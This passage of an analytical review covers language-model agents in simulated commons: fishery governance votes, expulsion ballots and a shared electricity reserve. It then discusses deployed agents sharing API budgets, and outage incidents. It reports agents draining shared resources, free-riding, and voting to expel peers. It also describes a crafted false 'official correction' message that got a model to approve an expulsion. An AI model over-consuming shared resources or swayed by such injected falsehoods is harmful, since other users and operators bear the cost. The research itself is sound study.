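Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced 11 successes, but in different ways. The treasury could cover a shortfall of seven fish a round for 14 rounds, so nobody had to leave, and ten of the 11 successful treasury groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute it, and only three of the eight models had groups that succeeded.

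With extended reasoning, all 11 successful groups expelled members. The 15 groups that reached the last round had about 33 survivors in total, or roughly two per group, although the lake could have fed four. Reasoning may not have made agents more willing to expel members in particular, because they passed more laws of every kind, 62% of proposals compared with 24% without it. GPT-5.4 Nano, which proposed no expulsions in the ordinary version, passed 29 of the 47 expulsions. Reasoning models often free-ride in public goods games, but here each agent also benefited from planning ahead to preserve the lake.

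A dictator could enact any valid law without a vote, and the program protected the dictator from expulsion. With three of the eight models, no dictator proposed an expulsion, so removing the vote could not help those dictators pass one. The improvement over ordinary voting could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Dictators enacted fewer laws, about three per run compared with 11 under extended reasoning, so the result does not isolate the effect of concentrated power.

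### The same expulsion on different ballots

To study voting, Rehm took one law from a run and asked individual agents to vote on versions of it. The law applies when the stock falls to a set threshold. It limits catches and then removes anyone who cannot reach seven fish. In one version, the threshold was just above the current stock, so the law would remove an agent immediately, and the ballot named that agent. In another, the threshold was ten fish, so nobody would leave yet, and the ballot listed no effects.

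Voters approved the immediate removal 8.3% of the time and the deferred one 54.7%. These percentages count individual votes, whereas a law needs a majority of the group. Models differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal in all 60 votes and approved the deferred one in all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

Rehm also tested versions that protected the selected agent instead of removing it. Approval was 60.1% for the immediate versions and 63.0% for the deferred ones. Voters therefore objected strongly to immediate removal and much less to deferred removal. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so the weaker objection was not simply due to overlooking it.

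A follow-up separated the timing from the name:

| Removal | Victim unnamed | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had the larger effect. Naming the voter cut approval of a deferred removal from 54% to 15%, while naming another agent cut it only from 56% to 51%. This resembles an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) recounts. They argued that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on general rules if they do not know how the rules will affect them. Voters in this test were not fully uncertain, because a careful voter could work out from the agents' catches who was at risk.

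Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs, but the deferred version is also a different policy. It removes someone only if the stock falls to ten fish, which may never happen, so a voter can reasonably consider it less harmful. Groups in the simulations enacted 66 deferred expulsion laws, of which only 24 came from runs that later removed anyone. A ten-fish threshold is also a poor rescue plan, since ten fish feed one agent. With the law and its timing held fixed, naming the victim on the ballot lowered approval by six points for an immediate removal and 22 points for a deferred one. Both effects are much smaller than the 46-point gap between the two original versions.

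### Notes that change the vote

In a separate test, agents cast 5,760 votes on a law that would immediately remove one named agent, either the voter or someone else. Some prompts began with a short note. When supply was insufficient, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about communal duty and 2.5% with one about self-interest.

The paper attributes this range to a single sentence, but each note is a short paragraph that comes close to telling the agent how to vote. The first calls willingness to enact such removals a virtue and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded". The second advises the agent to be sceptical, especially of proposals "that would remove you from the game". The results show how easily an operator can steer the vote, but they are weak evidence about what the models would choose without such notes.

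Another note permitted removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. Across all supply levels, this note lowered approval of another agent's removal from 50% to 22.5%. A note that the removed agent would not survive long lowered approval only to 39.6%. Rehm infers that due process deters agents more than a peer's death does. However, the proposed law met none of the conditions for removal, so agents who voted against it may simply have been following the rules.

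False information could also change votes. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an expulsion when fish were plentiful. The most effective message was presented as an official correction and contained false claims that the lake could not feed everyone, that the victim had consented and that support would follow. It raised approval from 3 of 40 votes to 37.

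### How much the agents govern

Elinor Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily activity, for example by limiting how much each person may catch. Collective-choice rules govern how people change the operational rules, and constitutional rules govern collective choice. According to *Ostroms on self-governance*, she and her husband Vincent thought that a self-governing society needed all three.

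Agents in GovSim-SelfGovern write their own operational rules. This is more than in *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulated society in which a separate language-model module makes the laws. But Rehm set the voting procedure and the limits on what laws can do, and the agents cannot amend either. Ostrom, in *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), also sorts rules into seven types, which give a more detailed picture of who controls what:

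| Type of rule | What it determines | Who decides in GovSim-SelfGovern |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who may join or leave | Agents can expel members, but no newcomers arrive |
| Position | Which roles exist | Designer |
| Choice | What members may do | Agents can set catch limits |
| Payoff | Who bears costs and receives benefits | Agents can tax, fine and redistribute |
| Information | What members know | Designer |
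| Scope | Which outcomes rules can affect | Designer |
| Aggregation | How votes produce a decision | Designer |

The ban on creating resources does not make the group less self-governing, since real fishers cannot create more fish by passing a law either. Setting the ballot format for the group does, because a real community could decide to discuss a law clause by clause or to vote in secret. The controlled votes suggest that such details can decide whether a law passes. In another simulation, *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing the designer's rules could alter group outcomes even when the agents, their preferences and their payoffs stayed the same.

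Who makes the rules can affect how well people manage a shared resource. Ostrom describes a laboratory commons in which groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return, after subtracting the fines. In Colombia, forest users from five villages played a similar game under an imposed harvest limit, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection. They took more than users from five other villages who could talk but had no imposed limit.

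In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), language-model agents did not show the same advantage from making their own rules. Groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents played a public goods game in which the pool grew by half. Some groups wrote and voted on their own rules, while others received rules that an automated search had found beforehand. The self-governing groups averaged 0.38 and the groups with imposed rules averaged 0.47, on a score that could reach about 0.60.

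The imposed rules told agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who did not. The self-governing agents never proposed costly punishment in 30 runs across three games, although one of their rules set a 5% penalty for low contributions. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that groups are reluctant to make laws that punish their own members. In GovSim-SelfGovern, by contrast, agents readily proposed expulsions but then voted them down.

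When the pool shrank contributions by a quarter instead of increasing them, groups that wrote their own rules did better than groups with imposed rules, scoring 0.54 against 0.48. The imposed rules still required everyone to contribute. Ostrom observed this kind of fit between rules and local conditions in lasting institutions.

A vote also means less when all the voters are copies of one model, as they were in every GovSim-SelfGovern run. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that agents that seem separate may share systematic errors. Human voters bring different knowledge and interests to a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the deferred expulsion 60 times out of 60, so a second copy would have added nothing to that vote.

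## From simulated fisheries to resources that deployed agents share

Companies rarely use language-model agents to manage fisheries or pastures. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on something closer to a plausible job, replacing the lake with a shared electricity reserve. The agents drained the reserve whenever the group needed slightly more electricity than could be replaced. There is less evidence from deployed agents, and most of the recorded incidents have other causes.

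### An electricity reserve for four

Each of four agents manages a small electricity user that has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. A round goes like this:

1. **Day:** the reserve refills. Each agent stores its surplus in its own battery or contributes it to the reserve.
2. **Night:** each agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Its battery covers what it can, and the agent asks the reserve for some or all of the rest.
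3. **Shortage:** if the requests exceed the reserve, the program cuts them all by the same proportion. The agents buy what is missing from the grid at a high price.

An agent that stores its whole surplus is 2.75 kWh short every night, so the group needs 11 kWh from the reserve. Each agent has instructions to keep its own service running throughout the run. The instructions include a warning that heavy drawing lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to protect the reserve. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's requests, and they do not know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

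The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. It refills by the same logistic rule as the fishery with hidden payoffs, so it grows fastest at half capacity. The researchers varied only the growth rate, which sets the maximum amount the reserve can regain in a day. They ran each model ten times per growth rate, with four copies of the model in each group. The table shows the average shortfall below the half-full level, where 0% means the reserve never ended a night below half and 100% means it was always empty.

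| Most the reserve can regain per day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

With the slowest growth, 29 of 30 runs ended at least one night with the reserve practically empty. The success in the first row is weak evidence of restraint, because the rules let agents request only what they still need that night. Agents that don't waste their surplus can draw little more than 11 kWh net, which a reserve that regains 13.75 kWh can easily supply.

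### How the agents defeated their own aim

At the slowest growth rate, the group's needs exceed the reserve's best daily gain by 1.83 kWh. Each agent could close the gap by switching off about half a kilowatt-hour a night, including a small allowance for wear. If nobody does, the shortfall grows as the reserve shrinks. A reserve of 30 kWh regains 9.17 kWh in a day, one of 15 regains 6.9, and one of 5 regains 2.8. An empty reserve regains nothing, which leaves each agent 2.75 kWh short every night.

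The average Grok group emptied the reserve in about round 14. Over the remaining ten rounds, each agent went without about 27 kWh from the reserve. If all four had held back from the start, each would have gone without only about 12 kWh over the whole run. Each agent bought only about 7 of the 27 kWh from the grid, so it must have met most of the shortage by switching off flexible demand. The paper's three measures of damage don't include that loss. GPT groups lasted until about round 20, so restraint would have helped them little within 24 rounds, though it would have helped more in a longer run.

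Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the agents to impatient optimisers because selfishness alone does not explain the depletion. They calculated that four selfish optimisers would preserve the reserve if each round counted for 95% as much as the one before, but at 90% would drain it about as badly as Grok did.

The same percentages can also be read as the chance of another round, which gives an average of 20 rounds at 95% and 10 at 90%. Agents that expected a short run would also have looked impatient. The researchers acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could also produce this pattern.

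The experiment tested only one change that might count as a remedy, a higher reasoning effort at the slowest growth rate. It cut Gemini's average shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2%. GPT's rose from 39.4% to 46.3% and Grok's from 57.6% to 58.1%, but both differences could be due to chance. The experiment did not include communication, quotas or any form of enforcement.

### What deployed agents share

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a risk framework for the Australian government, gives the example of a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of API credits, which pay for a program's use of another service, such as a language model. Each agent works faster by using the service freely, so the team can run out of credits long before the reset, stalling even the agents that used little. The framework's physical examples are water in a reservoir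 and capacity on a transmission line. All three examples are illustrations, which the framework supports with simulations such as GovSim.

Computing services also limit how much a customer can use at once. Willis and colleagues describe many assistants, each with a different user, that share a rate-limited API and cannot negotiate. If too many assistants use the API heavily, it slows down for everyone. One person's agents can share a resource too. According to *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide a limited budget among several problems, more than 10% of users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex manage at least three agents at once in a given week.

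These resources recover in different ways, which changes the reason to hold back:

| Resource | What overuse does | What restores it | Does restraint make it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily API credits | Stops work until the reset | The reset | No |
| Rate-limited service | Causes delays and refusals | A pause in requests | No |
| Reservoir | Leaves less for later | Inflow | No, but the water keeps |
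| GovSim lake | Leaves fewer fish to breed | Breeding | Yes, up to its capacity |

Fish left in the GovSim lake multiply, but credits left in the pool do not, and another agent may spend them first. A selfish agent therefore has less reason to save credits than fish. But overuse does less lasting harm, because the pool is full again the next morning.

### Incidents on record

The clearest measured case of language-model agents interfering with one another is small. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report starting 11 Claude Code agents on 15 April 2026, all using one API key through one network connection point. Three agents failed after connection errors, when each had already used about 45,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which providers measure use. The researchers say that the API had enough capacity for all 11 and that starting them five seconds apart would have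 prevented the failures.

All 11 agents worked for the same people, and none of them chose how much of the connection to use, so this was poor scheduling rather than free-riding. The paper also reports failure rates of 72 to 100% for groups of ten or more agents without scheduling, but those agents were simple scripts that called a simulated API and stopped at the first error they could not recover from.

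*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents exceeded their budgets, sometimes because a program kept retrying a failed step. Whoever deployed the agents bore the cost, so most of these cases don't involve a commons. Eleven incidents in the catalogue are closer to a commons problem, because an agent assigned work to several others and the program failed to keep their combined spending within the budget. Khan drew the cases from public reports of software problems, so they can't be used to estimate how common overspending is.

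A much larger case is GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. *Second major outage in the same month* reports that an outage on 17 August 2026 stopped core services for nearly eight hours, and that monthly commits (saved changes to code) had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. In an April post quoted by DEV Community, GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, wrote that the company needed to design for 30 times its current scale, mainly because coding with agents was growing rapidly.

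Agents therefore probably contributed to the overload, but total commits count their work and people's together. Ordinary software made the outage longer. According to the newsletter Main Branch, a fault in the code editor VS Code turned each failed request into many more, raising traffic to one service from at most 9,000 requests a second to at least 70,000.

Crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk, are another separate cause. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers collecting training data for language models overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them down. This does not mean that a language model decided how fast to download the data.

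People using AI can also exhaust a shared resource. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and the volunteer moderators have limited time to check them. People decide how many papers to submit, so the cap is not evidence of how agents treat a commons.

### From the game to the workplace

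None of these incidents shows a language-model agent knowingly taking more than its share. The worry that deployed agents will do so rests mainly on the simulations, and the argument needs four premises:

1. An agent's behaviour in the game reflects a lasting tendency.
2. Real tasks give it the same incentives.
3. No outside limit stops it first.
4. Current models resemble the ones that researchers tested.

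Willis and colleagues themselves say that their results indicate risks and do not precisely predict what will happen in deployment.

### Is there a lasting tendency?

The energy experiment is some evidence of a lasting tendency. In all three model families, every run with a best daily gain of 10 kWh had a larger shortfall than every run with one of 11 kWh. GovSim groups have also collapsed in several replications and with different stories.

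The best objection is that behaviour depends heavily on the instructions. Willis and colleagues tested programs produced with collective and selfish prompts against every possible sequence of the other players' choices in a short four-player game. The table shows how often the programs cooperated, with results for collective prompts first and selfish prompts second.

| Model | Public goods | Commons |
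|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% → 8% | 51% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% → 9% | 67% → 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% → 14% | 33% → 12% |

Changing the prompt made more difference than changing the model in most of these comparisons. The effect was fairly regular, with similar words such as "altruistic" and "benevolent" producing similar programs in nearly every case. Researchers may therefore be able to measure a stable tendency for a model under a given kind of instruction, although votes on expulsion laws also shifted with details of the ballot. There is much less evidence that a model has a stable tendency regardless of its instructions.

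### Are the incentives the same?

Some deployments resemble a social dilemma. If competing companies' agents share a service, each company benefits from its own agent's heavy use, while all of them suffer the delays. Reid and colleagues associate this problem with agents from different organisations, where no single company controls the whole group.

But many agents that share a budget have the same owner, who gains nothing when one of them crowds out another. The choice also differs, because a GovSim agent directly chooses how much to take, whereas a coding agent decides how to fix a fault, and that decision determines how much it uses the service. The coding agent may not know that anyone else is using the service, or that the service is close to its limit.

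Sharing a budget can lead to waste even without a conflict of interest. *R³-Bench* gave six flagship models sets of six problems, with one budget for each set. The models failed to solve some problems that they had solved when given them separately, because they divided the budget badly. A company could see similar waste among its agents and mistake it for selfishness.

### Does anything stop the agents first?

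A GovSim fisher can request all the fish in the lake, but commercial services usually refuse requests above a limit, and their operators can slow traffic when the system is under strain. GitHub (2026) used such protections to contain its August incidents. Limits can also be simple to build, and they can work regardless of how much agents would prefer to spend. When Khan tested the kind of delegation error behind the 11 incidents, an unprotected program exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while one with a properly locked spending counter never did.

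This is the strongest objection to applying the simulations to commercial services, but it is incomplete. Khan also found 28 cases in which software maintainers acknowledged that their agent frameworks lacked adequate budget controls. And a limit on each user doesn't necessarily keep the total within capacity. If a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second allows each of 200 users ten a second, they can all obey the limit and still send 2,000.

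Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't solve the problem when organisations compete, because agents that hold back lose out to agents that don't. They recommend quotas, prices or rationing enforced by the shared system, along with automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high. Contracts and reputation could also help if someone can verify what agents did. The simulated commons is a closer guide to deployed systems in which nobody can measure or restrict use.

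### Do current models resemble the ones tested?

The models in the energy experiment drained the reserve, even though they are newer than most of those tested in GovSim. However, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small versions of their families, and the main tests used low reasoning effort. Gemini did better at high effort, which suggests that a more capable system might preserve the reserve, but GPT and Grok did not improve, which suggests that extra reasoning is not enough by itself. Flagship models also budgeted poorly in *R³-Bench*, so stronger models may not share well, although that test had no competing agents.

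### A test closer to deployment

A better test would give agents ordinary work that requires the shared resource. For example, several teams of agents, each working for a different owner, could repair software using one rate-limited service. Researchers would first run each agent alone to measure what it can do and how much of the service it needs. They would then reduce the service's capacity in steps, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did with the growth rate, and record how much work each team finishes and how much it delays the others.

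Experimenters should tell some groups of agents, but not others, that the service is shared and close to its limit. If agents cut back only when told, the problem is missing information. If they are told and still use more than the group can sustain, that is better evidence of free-riding. Experimenters could also replace the agents with simple scripts that send requests at the same pace but never adapt. If the scripts produce some of the same failures, the models' choices are not needed to explain those failures.

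The test should include current models in mixed groups, with several versions of the instructions that companies use. It should be run once with normal quotas and retry rules and once with weaker ones, to show how much these limits contribute.

To test whether the games predict how agents use shared resources, researchers could have 20 or more models play GovSim and then do the shared work. If the models that overfish also crowd out other teams, GovSim would be useful for screening agents before deployment. The comparison would have to account for general ability, since a capable model might do well at both tasks for reasons unrelated to restraint. Finally, researchers would check the predictions against usage records from real deployments, counting the requests an agent chose to make separately from those its software repeated automatically.
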